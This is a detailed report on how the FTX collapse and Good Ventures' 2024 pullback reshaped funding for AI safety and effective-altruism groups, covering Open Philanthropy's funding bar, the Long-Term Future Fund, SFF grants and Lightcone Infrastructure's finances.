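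The recovered money came largely from a few recipients. If the $70 million includes the Effective Ventures settlement, as the dates suggest, it made up 38% of the total, and the other payments averaged less than $1 million each. These figures cover more than the Future Fund and exclude individuals such as Kettnaker and Elizabeth.

The AI grants are even less well documented. The Future Fund had made 76 of them by mid-June 2022. The beginning and end of the Alignment Research Center's grant are documented, but only the beginning of the Center for AI Safety's funding is. For most of the others, there seems to be no public account of whether the money arrived or what became of the work. *Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI* listed Cornell University as the recipient of $1.5 million for AI safety research, but Cornell did not respond when Reuters asked about its grants.

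The known cases are not a representative sample. An organisation with a lawyer, a website and other donors can more easily publish a statement, which is likely to describe an orderly return. Someone who quietly took another job has no reason to write one. Press coverage, by contrast, tends to focus on the people who lost most. Neither group is a sound basis for estimating a closure rate.

### FTX's shares in Anthropic

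FTX's $500 million investment in Anthropic, a stake of about 8%, kept its value through the bankruptcy, unlike FTX's grants. According to Unchained, a cryptocurrency news outlet, FTX bought the shares in 2021 through a subsidiary, Clifton Bay, although Anthropic's funding round is usually dated to 2022.

Anthropic was less exposed to a clawback than the grantees were. It had given up shares in exchange for the cash, so it would have been hard to argue that FTX had received less than equivalent value. The estate could also recover value by selling the shares, whereas it could only ask grantees to return the money.

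Some FTX customers objected to the estate's plan to sell its Anthropic stake. Judge John Dorsey approved the sale in early 2024 after the estate reached a compromise with them, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's summary of Wall Street Journal coverage. By then Anthropic had become much more valuable, and Amazon had agreed in September 2023 to invest up to $4 billion. The estate first sold about two-thirds of the stake for $884 million. The largest buyer was ATIC Third International Investment Company, which has ties to the Abu Dhabi government and bought 16 million shares for nearly $500 million, according to Blockworks' *FTX to sell $884M of Anthropic shares*. The trading firm Jane Street bought nearly $100 million worth, and Fidelity-managed funds bought over $44 million.

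At that price the whole stake was worth more than two and a half times what FTX had paid. The estate eventually received about $1.3 billion, roughly 18 times what it had recovered from all nonprofits by March 2024. That money went towards repaying FTX's creditors, so the rise in value did not replace the grants that other AI groups had lost.

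## How the remaining funders responded to the collapse

When a funder closes, its grantees apply to the remaining funders. Suppose two foundations each support 50 projects of similar quality, and one of them fails. The other now has 100 good candidates and money for 50. If it chooses on merit alone, it will take on about 25 of the failed foundation's projects and drop about 25 of its own. About half of the groups that lose funding will never have had a grant from the failed foundation.

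A grantmaker's funding bar is the expected value a grant must reach before the grantmaker will make it. In the example, the bar rises for every applicant even though the surviving foundation has lost no money. This complicates comparing the Future Fund's grantees with Open Philanthropy's, because the collapse also made it harder for Open Philanthropy's grantees to get money.

### Open Philanthropy's pause

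The money Open Philanthropy directed had no exposure to FTX, but in November 2022 Holden Karnofsky, then its co-chief executive, announced that it would pause most new commitments on AI risk, pandemics and effective altruism community growth. Open Philanthropy expected that if FTX's money disappeared, it would consider many more projects and fund a lower percentage of them. Karnofsky also noted that the available capital had fallen over the year, partly because of a drop in the share price of Meta, Facebook's parent company, and that the longtermist community was growing. Open Philanthropy would therefore probably have raised its funding bar somewhat even without the collapse.

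During the pause, Open Philanthropy honoured existing commitments and paid what its core grantees needed to avoid serious disruption. It also made some urgent grants, mostly small ones that seemed well above any funding bar it was likely to set. Others could still apply, but staff did not evaluate most of their applications. Karnofsky expected the pause to last about a month, and it ended around the turn of the year. A new AI safety group with no connection to FTX could therefore have waited weeks for an answer.

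Open Philanthropy also invited the Future Fund's grantees to apply to it for funding, and they could reuse the proposals they had written for the Future Fund. The call covered people who had lost promised money and those who had received money and wanted to set it aside for FTX's creditors. Devex's *What will FTX’s collapse mean for global health and development* reported the offer alongside the case of the Rajalakshmi Children Foundation, which had expected several years of support and was looking for other donors.

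Open Philanthropy planned to judge these applicants by its usual standard, with some allowance for the benefits of continuity, and warned that it might reject a sizeable fraction. It did not expect to insure grantees against clawbacks, though some had hoped it would. Insurance could have made lawsuits more likely, since a bankruptcy estate has more reason to sue a small grantee if somebody richer will pay. There seems to be no public total for the grants made through the call.

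Some readers thought Open Philanthropy should spend more for a year or so instead of raising its bar at once. They argued that the people, the project ideas and the Future Fund's vetting were all still there, so an extra dollar should achieve more than usual. They also argued that if Open Philanthropy expected new donors to arrive later, it should have lowered its bar in advance. Others replied that a grant from FTX did not prove a project was good, and that it made little sense to sustain a weak project for a year if nobody would fund it afterwards. One suggested three-month exit grants so that people could find other work. The disagreement was largely about how good the Future Fund's grants had been, which Open Philanthropy addressed directly when it set its new bar.

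### How Open Philanthropy set the new bar

On 30 January 2023 Karnofsky explained how Open Philanthropy had reached its new guidance. Staff first ranked nearly all the longtermist grants the organization had made in the previous 18 months, along with some grants by FTX-associated funders. They ranked one grant above another if they would rather have made that one. They sometimes split a large grant into parts, because the first million dollars may do much more for a project than the second. Each team leader ranked the team's own grants, and Karnofsky merged the lists, mostly deferring to the leaders.

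They then estimated how much they could spend each year. If a fund earns a real return *r* and wants to use up its capital in *n* years, it can spend the fraction *r* / (1 − (1 + *r*)^−*n*) of its starting capital every year. Open Philanthropy's *We’re no longer “pausing most new longtermist funding commitments”* gave the results for 20 and 50 years at a 5% return, and the other rows follow from the same formula:

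| Years until the money runs out | Share of starting capital spent each year | Annual spending from $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23% | $231 million |
| 10 | 13% | $130 million |
| 20 | 8% | $80 million |
| 50 | 5.5% | $55 million |

At a spending rate of a little under 5% a year, the money never runs out. To know how much capital these percentages applied to, Open Philanthropy also had to guess what share of its funds would go to longtermist work. It assumed 30% to 50%, which Karnofsky called conservative.

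Finally, staff divided the ranked list into tiers and calculated the cost of funding everything down to each tier. They decided to fund everything in tier 4 or better, and to fund tier 5 under certain conditions, such as when a grant took little time to investigate. Karnofsky described the exercise as "very messy" and said the final choice involved a lot of intuition.

About 40% of the money that Open Philanthropy had granted in the previous 18 months would have reached tier 4, and about 70% would have reached tier 5. Karnofsky's best estimate was that 55% would have qualified under the new rules. A commenter who searched the public database counted 142 longtermist grants in that period, worth about $235 million. On that count, Open Philanthropy would have rejected $70 million to $140 million of those grants.

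Karnofsky, however, expected longtermist funding to stay flat or rise in the coming years, because so many good projects now lacked a funder. He expected better grants to replace the excluded ones, with some going to the Future Fund's former grantees. The 45% therefore measures how much Open Philanthropy expected its choice of grants to change. It doesn't show how many groups were affected, because the ten largest grants made up more than half of the $235 million. Karnofsky did expect to discontinue more grants than usual, while giving the organisations time to plan.

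Outsiders could not check whether a grant met Open Philanthropy's funding bar, because staff defined it by comparison with specific past grants and did not tell grantees which tier they were in. Several grantees, including the research group Rethink Priorities, offered to have their tiers published. Other readers objected that people would treat a judgment about one grant as a verdict on the whole organisation, and that Open Philanthropy had probably ranked most carefully near the cut-off. When someone asked how much more valuable a grant now had to be, the reply was that nobody could say, because Open Philanthropy had ranked grants for lack of reliable numbers on their value.

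In the most substantial objection, one commenter asked why the money should be spent over 20 to 50 years if advanced AI might arrive within ten. Karnofsky had written that spending under the new policy could roughly double before it would be on pace to use up the capital in about 20 years. That implies spending about 4% of the capital a year, slightly less than the 5% return he assumed, so the capital would have grown. Using it up in ten years would have required roughly three times as much spending each year.

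Open Philanthropy replied that it might want extra money in a later "crunch time", when it would know more about what to fund. Even a 10% to 25% chance that AI would take longer was some reason to hold money back. It also said it would have spent faster if the grants further down the list had been good enough, but after looking at the list it did not think they were. The quality of those grants was the central question, and only people who could see the list could judge it. Open Philanthropy later concluded that it had spent too slowly on technical AI safety, which gives the critics some support.

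### The Long-Term Future Fund

The Long-Term Future Fund uses donations to pay for small projects, mostly on AI and pandemics. It is one of four funds run by EA Funds, and its managers are mostly researchers who evaluate grants part-time. Anyone can apply at any time, so it was an obvious place for the Future Fund's smaller grantees to go. Linchuan Zhang, one of the fund's managers, reported that it had paid out $12 million in 2022 and received about 1,000 applications a year (Linch 2023).

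The fund was closely tied to Open Philanthropy, which supplied 40% of its money in 2022. The fund's chair, Asya Bergal, also worked for Open Philanthropy, as did the chair of its sister fund, the EA Infrastructure Fund, which pays for effective altruism community building. Claire Zabel, who supervised both of them at Open Philanthropy, sat on the board of the charity that housed EA Funds. An applicant whom Open Philanthropy had turned down might reasonably have wondered whether the fund would judge their application independently.

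After the Future Fund closed, EA Funds and Open Philanthropy both wanted the field to have a grantmaker that was visibly independent of Open Philanthropy. In August 2023, EA Funds announced that the two organizations would separate. The chairs of two of its funds would step down, and a different board member would take over Zabel's role. Open Philanthropy would also stop giving the two funds fixed grants and would instead add $2 to every $1 from other donors for six months, up to $3.5 million for each fund.

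Zabel wanted the match to amplify the judgment of people outside Open Philanthropy who had examined the funds and thought them worth supporting. Under the old arrangement, Open Philanthropy might have responded to an extra dollar from a donor by giving a dollar less and spending it on something else, so the donor would in effect have been giving to Open Philanthropy's other projects. The match excluded very large donors, such as anyone who seemed to be giving more than $20 million a year to the wider field, because Zabel did not want the funds to depend more on the existing major donors.

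The Long-Term Future Fund wanted to grant about $1 million a month. That was what it had spent in 2022, but it had raised its bar since then, so its managers thought they could find as many good projects at a higher standard. With a contribution to running costs, the target for six months was $6.2 million:

| Stage | From donors | With the match | Short of the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast without an appeal | $0.7M | $2.1M | $4.1M |
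| 13 September 2023 | $1.1M | $3.3M | $2.9M |
| 21 December 2023, match filled | at least $1.75M | at least $5.25M | at most $0.95M |

The $450,000 monthly gap the fund reported in 2023 corresponds to the September row. The $3.3 million would have paid for about $550,000 of grants a month, just over half the 2022 level. Lawrence Chan, an AI safety researcher who evaluated a batch of applications, wanted to fund between a third and a half of them, but the fund was on course to support far fewer. Some of the most urgent applications came from people who had just finished MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, and needed money to continue the work they began there.

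FTX's collapse was only partly responsible for the gap. Linch attributed the fall in donations to the greater needs of other longtermist groups after FTX and to losses in technology shares and cryptocurrency. Open Philanthropy had also replaced a guaranteed contribution with a conditional one. If its 40% share applied to the $12 million, it had been giving about $2.4 million every six months. The match offered more than that, but only if other donors gave $1.75 million first.

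Other donors gave enough to fill Open Philanthropy's match, so the Long-Term Future Fund largely avoided the shortfall it had forecast. It also received about $760,000 in late 2023 from a grant round funded mainly by Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype and another of the field's largest donors. The separation from Open Philanthropy was less successful at diversifying the fund's money. Open Philanthropy provided two-thirds of the $5.25 million needed to fill the match, compared with 40% of the fund's money in 2022, though other donors now decided how much it gave.

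The EA Infrastructure Fund did much worse. It had relied on Open Philanthropy for 84% of its money in 2022 and wanted about $5 million for the same six months. By early January 2024, with a few weeks left, it had claimed only about $1.5 million of Open Philanthropy's $3.5 million match. Donors seem to have been more willing to replace money for AI and pandemic work than for building the effective altruism movement, which Bankman-Fried had belonged to.

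### The Survival and Flourishing Fund and emergency grants

Tallinn gives mainly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which normally recommends grants in two rounds a year. Since 2022 it had also offered faster "speculation grants", which volunteers could approve between rounds. According to the fund's *Ongoing Speculation Grant Announcement*, about 20 volunteers shared a budget of roughly $4 million. Each volunteer's budget later grows or shrinks depending on how the evaluators in the main round rate their grants.

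After the collapse, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Speculation Grants as an expedited funding source* put the combined budget for speculation grants at about $10 million. Tallinn had increased it in response to what *SFF is doubling speculation rapid grant budgets* called extraordinary need. One commenter understood that the main round's budget was not growing, which would mean the money arrived sooner but did not add to the total. Early money would still have helped a group that had to pay salaries in December. Individuals could not apply unless a charity hosted their project, which ruled out many of the people who had relied on regrants.

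The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2022-H2 S-Process Recommendations* (2022) list 28 grants from the second half of the year, totaling about $9.5 million. Six recipients had already received speculation grants worth about $670,000 in total, so most of the enlarged budget must have gone to later applicants or remained unspent at that point. The largest grant, almost $2.2 million, went to the Alignment Research Center, which had set aside its FTX money. Lightcone Infrastructure, which had also received FTX money, got $1 million, of which $400,000 came early.

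Tallinn's giving then rose sharply. Ville and Jona, who surveyed effective altruism funding in autumn 2023, estimated that the Survival and Flourishing Fund granted roughly $18 million in 2022 and $21 million in the first half of 2023. The fund expected to distribute another $21.3 million from the second half, including $9.6 million through Lightspeed Grants, a separate programme funded mostly by Tallinn (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). That brought the year's total to about $42 million, $24 million more than in 2022. The increase was probably the largest replacement for the Future Fund's money, though not all of it went to AI, and the surge of interest in AI after ChatGPT may explain part of it. Speculation grants also continued after the emergency, and by February 2025 about 40 people had a combined $20 million to give, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF’s Speculation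 Grants Program*.

Much less funding was available to individuals in immediate trouble. Nonlinear, a small effective altruist organisation, offered bridge grants of under $10,000 from its own budget and from private donors. An intern there reported that it had received about 40 applications and approved around ten of the most urgent, so it can have paid out no more than about $100,000 by then. About eight applicants had needed an answer within a week, and one within three days.

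### Programmes that continued elsewhere

Ville and Jona counted five new grantmaking bodies in 2023. Four of them, including Lightspeed Grants, planned to give a total of between $8.5 million and $9.7 million that year, though it was unclear how much of this was new money. Even if all of it was new, the total was about 6% of what the Future Fund had committed.

One of the five, the online charitable funding platform Manifund, took up regranting, the Future Fund's preferred method. Its regrantors had about $2 million in 2023, whereas the Future Fund's had committed more than $50 million. The Future Fund had typically given each of its first 21 regrantors at least $250,000, so Manifund's whole regranting budget would have covered only eight of them at that minimum. That was enough to keep the method in use, but it could support far fewer researchers.

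The Future Fund had also opened a contest in September 2022 for arguments that would change its views about the future of AI, with a top prize of $1.5 million. The fund collapsed before the contest closed. In 2023, Open Philanthropy launched the AI Worldviews Contest for essays on when human-level AI might arrive and how likely it was to cause an existential catastrophe. The largest prizes were $50,000.

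### Whether money or staff time was scarcer

By autumn 2023, the Long-Term Future Fund said it had good applications but too little money, while Open Philanthropy had money but too few staff. Ajeya Cotra, then Open Philanthropy's only grantmaker working mainly on technical AI safety, wrote in September that all its teams working on AI were quite understaffed and could not evaluate every plausible grant. Ville and Jona noted that its wider group working on catastrophic risks was hiring for 16 positions.

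Open Philanthropy's decisions support Cotra's account, although she was describing her own workload and understaffed teams have an interest in saying they are understaffed. Under the January guidance, a tier-5 grant had to take little staff time, among other conditions, so some projects could miss out because nobody had time to examine them. Open Philanthropy had made 142 longtermist grants in 18 months, far fewer than the Future Fund made, with a lighter review, in its first three and a half months. The Future Fund's closure therefore removed a large part of the field's capacity to approve small projects.

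A shortage of staff affects small grants most, because a $50,000 project can take nearly as long to assess as a much larger one. Even if Open Philanthropy had received the Future Fund's unspent money, it would have struggled to give it to the same people. Funding other grantmakers took less staff time, and the match for the Long-Term Future Fund moved $3.5 million to small projects without Open Philanthropy's staff having to investigate each one. That was less than a tenth of what Open Philanthropy gave to AI safety in 2023.

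Money was still a constraint in late 2022 and early 2023, when Open Philanthropy was planning for less capital and more applicants. By autumn 2023, lack of money seems to have mattered less to Open Philanthropy, while smaller funders were still short of it. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, had heard for years that alignment grantmakers lacked good projects to fund, but in July 2023 he wrote that most of them now lacked money. He was relying mainly on word of mouth, and his account fits the smaller funders better than it fits Open Philanthropy. An applicant could therefore be turned down by a small fund that liked the project but could not afford it, then wait at a large one that had the money but nobody free to read the proposal.

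## What Good Ventures stopped funding, and why

Open Philanthropy's grantmakers were short of time. In June 2024, Good Ventures said its own leaders were too, and gave this as its reason for leaving some areas.

### The statement of June 2024

In the statement, Good Ventures wrote that it had expanded its giving rapidly over the previous couple of years as it worked towards a "spend-down" rate, a pace that would eventually use up its money. It said it had not planned adequately for the significant time and energy each new area took from its leaders. It apologised to the grantees who would lose support. It accepted that it was "very likely" leaving significant opportunities to others, and hoped that fields with more donors would prove more resilient in the long run.

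Good Ventures did not name the areas, explain how it had chosen them or give a timetable for ending grants. It also did not mention its reputation, which soon became the main subject of argument. Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, posted the statement on the EA Forum on 14 June 2024, according to the forum's page on *Good Ventures*. His only example was digital minds. A small donor asked for the full list, because other funders and people starting organisations needed to know which areas had lost a backer. Moskovitz declined to discuss specific decisions because, he said, critics used every extra detail as "additional attack surface area". He later explained that he meant critics within effective altruism. Without those details, other donors had to work out for themselves who needed money, which made it harder for them to step in as Good Ventures hoped.

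Later remarks support Good Ventures' claim that it made the decision itself. Berger wrote that this was not a case in which Good Ventures had left Open Philanthropy to weigh the pros and cons, and Moskovitz wrote that he did not trust Open Philanthropy's judgement enough. An anonymous commenter suspected that some of Open Philanthropy's leaders also wanted to drop these areas, but gave no verifiable evidence. The two organisations' leadership did overlap, since Moskovitz and Tuna both sat on Open Philanthropy's board, though Moskovitz said he would be happy to leave it.

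### Which AI-related areas it affected

Some of the evidence comes from Good Ventures or its adviser, and some from grantees who lost funding. The rest is inference, and the broadest claims tend to have the weakest evidence.

| Area | Confirmed by Good Ventures or its adviser | Stated by a grantee | Inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital minds | Good Ventures did not plan to fund it | – | Rethink Priorities missed funding it would otherwise have had |
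| Rationality community | Moskovitz no longer wanted responsibility for it | Lightcone could no longer get grants | The exclusion covered the whole community |
| Right-of-centre AI policy | Good Ventures declined some kinds of advocacy | – | Good Ventures avoided anything even slightly right of centre |
| Macrostrategy and futurism | Good Ventures considered a narrower range before October 2025 | – | – |

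Rethink Priorities thought the June decision had probably cost it significant funding for its work on digital minds, but called this estimate speculative.

The rationality community grew up around LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning better, and many of its members worried about AI early. Oliver Habryka runs Lightcone Infrastructure, which operates the forum. Citing an email he had received, he wrote that Lightcone obviously worked on AI safety, but apparently in a way that Open Philanthropy could no longer fund. Moskovitz did not dispute this, and wrote that he no longer wanted to be "responsible for that community", even if supporting it seemed to do good on balance.

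The June 2024 decision explains only part of Lightcone's losses, which had begun earlier. By Habryka's account, Lightcone asked Open Philanthropy for money about 14 months before the announcement. After six months of delays, Open Philanthropy told him that it was not interested in any of Lightcone's projects except LessWrong.

In *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?* (2024), a question thread on the EA Forum, a commenter named Austin wrote that many kinds of AI safety work also seemed to have lost access to Good Ventures' money. His main evidence was a comment that its author, Habryka, had labelled as speculation. Austin also suspected that Open Philanthropy had seen projects he was involved in, including Manifund, as a reputational risk. Open Philanthropy had never funded those projects, so they don't count as withdrawals.

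Accounts differ on how much right-of-centre policy work was excluded. Habryka claimed that Open Philanthropy avoided anything even slightly right of centre in policy. Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI governance and policy there, gave a narrower account in his forum posts, *lukeprog's quick takes*. He wrote that Good Ventures had told his team "some time ago" that it was not the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy. He did not define those kinds, called the boundaries fuzzy, and did not link the exclusion to the June 2024 announcement.

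Readers looking for counter-examples to Habryka's claim found three grants to the Niskanen Center, a centrist think tank with libertarian origins, for work on immigration, and a 2021 grant to a criminal justice programme at the American Conservative Union. These grants show that Open Philanthropy had funded such groups, but they are weak evidence about Good Ventures' attitude to AI policy after 2023, because none was for AI and the only one with a date is from 2021.

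Muehlhauser also argued that the exclusion made little practical difference. He wrote that his team had searched for good right-of-centre projects for years and found few, and that it could recommend those to donors besides Good Ventures, more than 20 of whom Open Philanthropy regularly advised. Habryka replied that the team did not know most of the people who could do this work, partly because of earlier choices by the two organisations. Few people will start a group that they expect the largest funder to reject, so a shortage of applicants could result from the exclusion. But if the search had gone on for years, the shortage probably began before the exclusion.

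The evidence of withdrawal is weakest for macrostrategy. In October 2025, Open Philanthropy reported that Good Ventures would widen the range of work it considered, which implied that the range had been narrower. Nobody from either organisation said so publicly in June 2024, though Habryka named macrostrategy among the subjects he feared would suffer.

Outside AI, Good Ventures left work on the welfare of wild animals and of invertebrates such as farmed shrimp and insects.

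### Moskovitz's reasons

Moskovitz replied at length to comments under Berger's post. He has since deleted his account, and his comments are now anonymous. Other comments in the thread are anonymous too, according to *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures*, a forum post introducing a 2025 podcast. But older copies of his profile page show many of his comments under his name, and another participant quoted several of the rest as his.

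Moskovitz wrote that energy, attention, stress and political influence were "more finite than capital". He spent some energy on nearly every area he funded, and more on those he doubted. He gave insect welfare as an example. He had thought about it for a long time and could imagine being persuaded, but so far he had not been, and he wanted someone who felt strongly about it to take over. It cost little money, but there were more and more small areas like it, and he had deferred to others about them "for a really long time, until it became too much".

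One reader asked why digital minds should take more of the donors' attention than technical AI safety research, which Good Ventures was keeping. The June statement does not explain the difference, since a new area of either kind would take time to learn. Moskovitz replied to similar questions that Good Ventures had cut areas where conviction was low and the potential for "pain" was greatest. An area could therefore use up attention because he had to defend it, even if it received little money. He was willing to put up with a great deal of stress for a cause he believed in, and gave the example of the couple's national political work in 2024, which he kept up despite his anxiety about retribution.

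Moskovitz also felt responsible for what his money made possible. He no longer wanted to wake up to find somebody he loathed "getting platformed only to discover I paid for the platform". He did not think that putting other people between himself and the grants would solve this. He had once proposed giving an independent regrantor an endowment, but his team convinced him that critics would still hold him responsible. As an example, he said that in 2019 he and Tuna had funded a group that later supported Chesa Boudin, San Francisco's controversial district attorney. The grant was for unrelated work, and Moskovitz had not voted for Boudin, but many people in the city still blamed the couple for supporting him. A public clarification helped only a little.

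This reason applied most directly to the rationality community. Rationalists practise what they call decoupling, judging a person's argument on one subject regardless of their opinions on others. Moskovitz thought this made room for people with fringe views, even at events that rationalists did not run. He wrote that other people could choose their own norms, but he could choose "whether I fuel it". Habryka answered that rationalists were extremely selective about whom they respected, and that listening to someone's argument was different from welcoming the person.

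Finally, Moskovitz thought some areas had downsides for the wider movement. He thought research on digital minds encouraged outsiders to think that people feared AI because it might become conscious, as in "Terminator scenarios", when AI could cause a catastrophe in many other ways. He still considered the dropped areas generally valuable in expectation, and he hoped another funder would fund research on digital minds and explain it to the public.

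A commenter doubted that spreading grants among several funders would protect the movement, since other funders might care less than Good Ventures about how their grants reflected on AI safety. FTX had quickly funded projects that later made Open Philanthropy look bad. Moskovitz claimed only that having several funders would reduce some of the risks some of the time.

### Whether "PR risk" is a fair summary

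Moskovitz objected when most readers reduced the withdrawals to public relations. He wrote that "PR risk" was "an unnecessarily narrow mental frame" for what Good Ventures was doing.

The confusion came partly from an early exchange. Habryka had guessed that the couple's strongest opinions concerned things that could damage their reputation, or that were generally "weird" in a way that might place more burdens on them. Moskovitz replied that this was basically right. He later explained that he had read the part after "or" as going beyond reputation and had meant to endorse that wider reading. He withdrew the reply and asked people to quote him instead of paraphrasing him. Habryka said he had also meant more than public relations. The reply is therefore poor evidence that Moskovitz was mainly protecting his image.

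Reputation still played some part in the decision. He worried about how digital minds would affect the public's view of AI safety, and the Boudin case had to do with his own public image. One commenter checked the public relations explanation against press coverage and found that critical articles had mostly attacked subjects Good Ventures still funded, above all AI risk, though the commenter thought Wytham Abbey might be an exception. That makes the cuts an odd choice if Good Ventures mainly wanted to avoid bad press, but it may have feared future articles.

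Good Ventures' decision to stop funding the rationality community is hard to explain by concern about publicity alone. A commenter on the podcast post, who admitted to knowing little of the background, thought Moskovitz's main objection was moral. In the commenter's view, Moskovitz considered some views that the community tolerated racist and did not want to pay for them. Moskovitz's remark about the platform suggests the same motive, but he did not explain the whole decision that way. The commenter also noted that people sometimes argue about reputation to avoid a long quarrel about the views themselves. If that happened here, the public discussion would exaggerate how much reputation mattered.

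### Habryka's case

Habryka accepted that donors were entitled to care about their reputation, but he called Good Ventures' restrictions a blacklist. A funder with too little time can work on fewer problems. In Habryka's view, Good Ventures had instead kept working on AI risk and barred some of the people in the field because of their methods, associations or conclusions.

Habryka thought this dangerous because nobody yet understands AI risk well enough to know which conclusions to rule out. People studied digital minds because they believed it would help AI turn out well, and he expected their findings to affect technical choices, especially in AI control, which seeks ways to use AI systems safely even if they don't share their developers' aims. Another commenter noted that humans might one day pay AI systems to reveal that they are misaligned, which would require knowing what, if anything,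 those systems want. Habryka wanted funders to judge people by their consistency, the accuracy of their predictions and their track record.

His second argument was that a very substantial part of the money from outside Open Philanthropy existed because unusual ideas had attracted people such as Tallinn, Vitalik Buterin (a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum) and Jed McCaleb (a cryptocurrency entrepreneur). He credited organisations like LessWrong and the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, and research on subjects such as macrostrategy and decision theory with attracting them. If Good Ventures let such work wither, he expected fewer donors and less talent to arrive.

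Moskovitz found it counterintuitive that these donors would have stayed away without Open Philanthropy. But Habryka mainly claimed that the ideas had drawn them in, and that Open Philanthropy had at times helped pay for the ideas. It is plausible that the ideas drew them in, and Moskovitz's reply does not refute this. Neither man produced evidence, such as an account from one of the three donors, on whether Open Philanthropy's money was necessary.

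Moskovitz suggested that Habryka treat the episode as evidence of how unattractive his ideas were to people he might want to persuade. Habryka agreed that he should change his mind somewhat. Moskovitz also suspected that a broader, less unusual movement could have attracted more funders. The argument stalled partly because nobody can check whether that would have happened.

Habryka also thought Moskovitz exaggerated the burden of defending his grants, arguing that billionaires buy yachts without having to justify them. The Boudin case counts against this, because people held Moskovitz to account for a grant only remotely connected to the controversy.

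Habryka was not a neutral source. His organisation had lost money, and he thought the combined grants of Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures were harmful to the world, though he expected the vast majority of readers to disagree.

### Where the two agreed

Moskovitz largely conceded Habryka's point on the central factual question. He wrote that Good Ventures had first tried to separate good grants from bad ones with "a scalpel", but that his impressions when making grants had not matched the outcomes closely enough. He also lacked the time to get to know every grantee, so he had needed "broad strokes". Habryka thought that Berger's post should have made the policy's resemblance to a blacklist clearer, but he would not have called the post a lie.

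Moskovitz did not adopt the word "blacklist", and the two never settled how much of the rationality community the policy covered. They did agree that Good Ventures had excluded some work without judging each project on its merits, and that the field depended too heavily on one donor.

They disagreed about how to change that. Moskovitz wanted Open Philanthropy to find other large donors, so that he would become one of several. Habryka thought that a new donor giving more than about $200 million should hire some of Open Philanthropy's staff and set up a separate organisation. He feared that the staff would otherwise still consider Moskovitz's preferences when they advised the new donor.

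### The evidence for a chilling effect

Habryka was describing a chilling effect, in which people fear a funder's reaction and avoid work or statements without being told to. Some of the caution at Open Philanthropy was official policy. Berger announced that it would set a higher bar for grants that could draw on Good Ventures' limited attention. But with no published list, staff had to guess which grants those were, and cautious ones might rule out too many.

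Aceso Under Glass' *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* (2025) summarised a fuller version of the argument, which Habryka had made on its podcast. He believed that Moskovitz had become more concerned about his reputation around mid-2023 or early 2024. After that, he said, a project had to be obviously safe for Moskovitz's reputation, because Open Philanthropy's staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions. The hosts warned that the episode was one-sided. Open Philanthropy declined to record a reply but sent a written one.

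Moskovitz had acknowledged the effect in the 2024 discussion, writing that "there is empirically a chilling effect from my decisions". He added that he had not intended it and would try to reduce it. But he was relying on Habryka's reading of what Open Philanthropy's staff felt, because he did not work in their office and thought Habryka knew them better. His acknowledgement therefore adds little independent evidence of how strong the effect was.

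The other evidence is also testimony. Habryka said that several people at Open Philanthropy or close to it had told him it was very hesitant to fund anything that looked right-wing. He also guessed that publicly criticising Moskovitz could ruin a group's chance of a Good Ventures grant, but he did not suggest that criticising Open Philanthropy mattered nearly as much. Muehlhauser published examples of Open Philanthropy's staff and grantees criticising leading AI companies, but had to withdraw two of them because they were journalists whom Open Philanthropy had not funded. The remaining examples suggest that people felt free to criticise AI companies, but they don't show whether grantees felt free to criticise Moskovitz.

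Grantees who still hoped for renewal had reason to stay out of the discussion, which makes them hard to count. Habryka could speak openly partly because Lightcone had already lost its funding. He offered to bet on what a survey of Open Philanthropy's staff would find about their new constraints, but nobody seems to have run such a survey.

Muehlhauser doubted Habryka's broader claims, but his own post may provide some evidence for the effect. He wrote it because he kept encountering misconceptions about what Open Philanthropy would fund. People who overestimated how much Good Ventures had excluded could give up projects it would still have supported, and without a published list they could not easily find out they were wrong.

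## What happened to the work Good Ventures dropped

Good Ventures never listed the areas it left, so this account relies on the people who worked in them. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, is the best documented case. It lost funding in both shocks and has explained its finances in several long appeals for donations. Most of the figures below are Lightcone's own, from those appeals. Researchers on digital minds have published much less about their funding, and there is very little on right-of-centre AI policy or macrostrategy.

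### Lightcone before the losses

Lightcone's team rebuilt LessWrong in 2017 and opened the AI Alignment Forum, a companion site for technical research, the next year. In 2021 it began running the Lightcone Offices, a shared workspace for people working on AI risk. It then bought a hotel in Berkeley, California, for $16.5 million, renovated it for about $6 million, and opened it as Lighthaven, a campus for conferences and training programmes.

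FTX never paid for Lighthaven directly, but it encouraged Lightcone to "expand aggressively", according to *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, Habryka's November 2024 appeal for Lightcone Infrastructure. Habryka therefore never intended the venue to cover its costs, and projected that donors would have to make up a loss of about $1 million a year. The mortgage interest alone was $1 million a year, and Lightcone still owed it after the donors' circumstances changed.

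### The FTX grants and the lawsuit

FTX did give Lightcone money for other work. Court documents list payments on at least six dates in 2022 to the Center for Applied Rationality, the charity that then housed Lightcone. Three of those dates (18 August, 20 September and 3 October) fell in the 90 days before FTX's bankruptcy, the period from which its estate could most easily recover payments. Some of this money may have been for the center's own projects.

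By Habryka's account, Lightcone had spent its FTX money or committed it in contracts when FTX went bankrupt. It ran out of cash in early 2023, after paying for the renovation, and was in the red until about the third quarter of that year. It asked its two largest remaining funders for money to return to FTX's creditors. Open Philanthropy declined. It had already warned grantees that it did not expect to insure them against clawbacks.

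FTX sued Lightcone, though it rarely sued nonprofits. Lightcone returned about half of what the Future Fund had given it and spent another 15% on legal fees. Habryka wrote that the case took most of his energy in 2023.

Tallinn and a company connected with the Survival and Flourishing Fund provided $1.7 million for the settlement as an advance on later donations. Tallinn pays only half of each grant the fund recommends to Lightcone until he has withheld $1.29 million, so Lightcone needs almost $2.6 million in recommendations to clear the balance. It had not done so by December 2025, three years after FTX failed, and was still receiving only half of what its last large institutional funder recommended.

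That income was already limited because about half of the fund's evaluators have usually had to abstain from judging Lightcone. Many of them are friends of its staff.

### How Open Philanthropy's support ended

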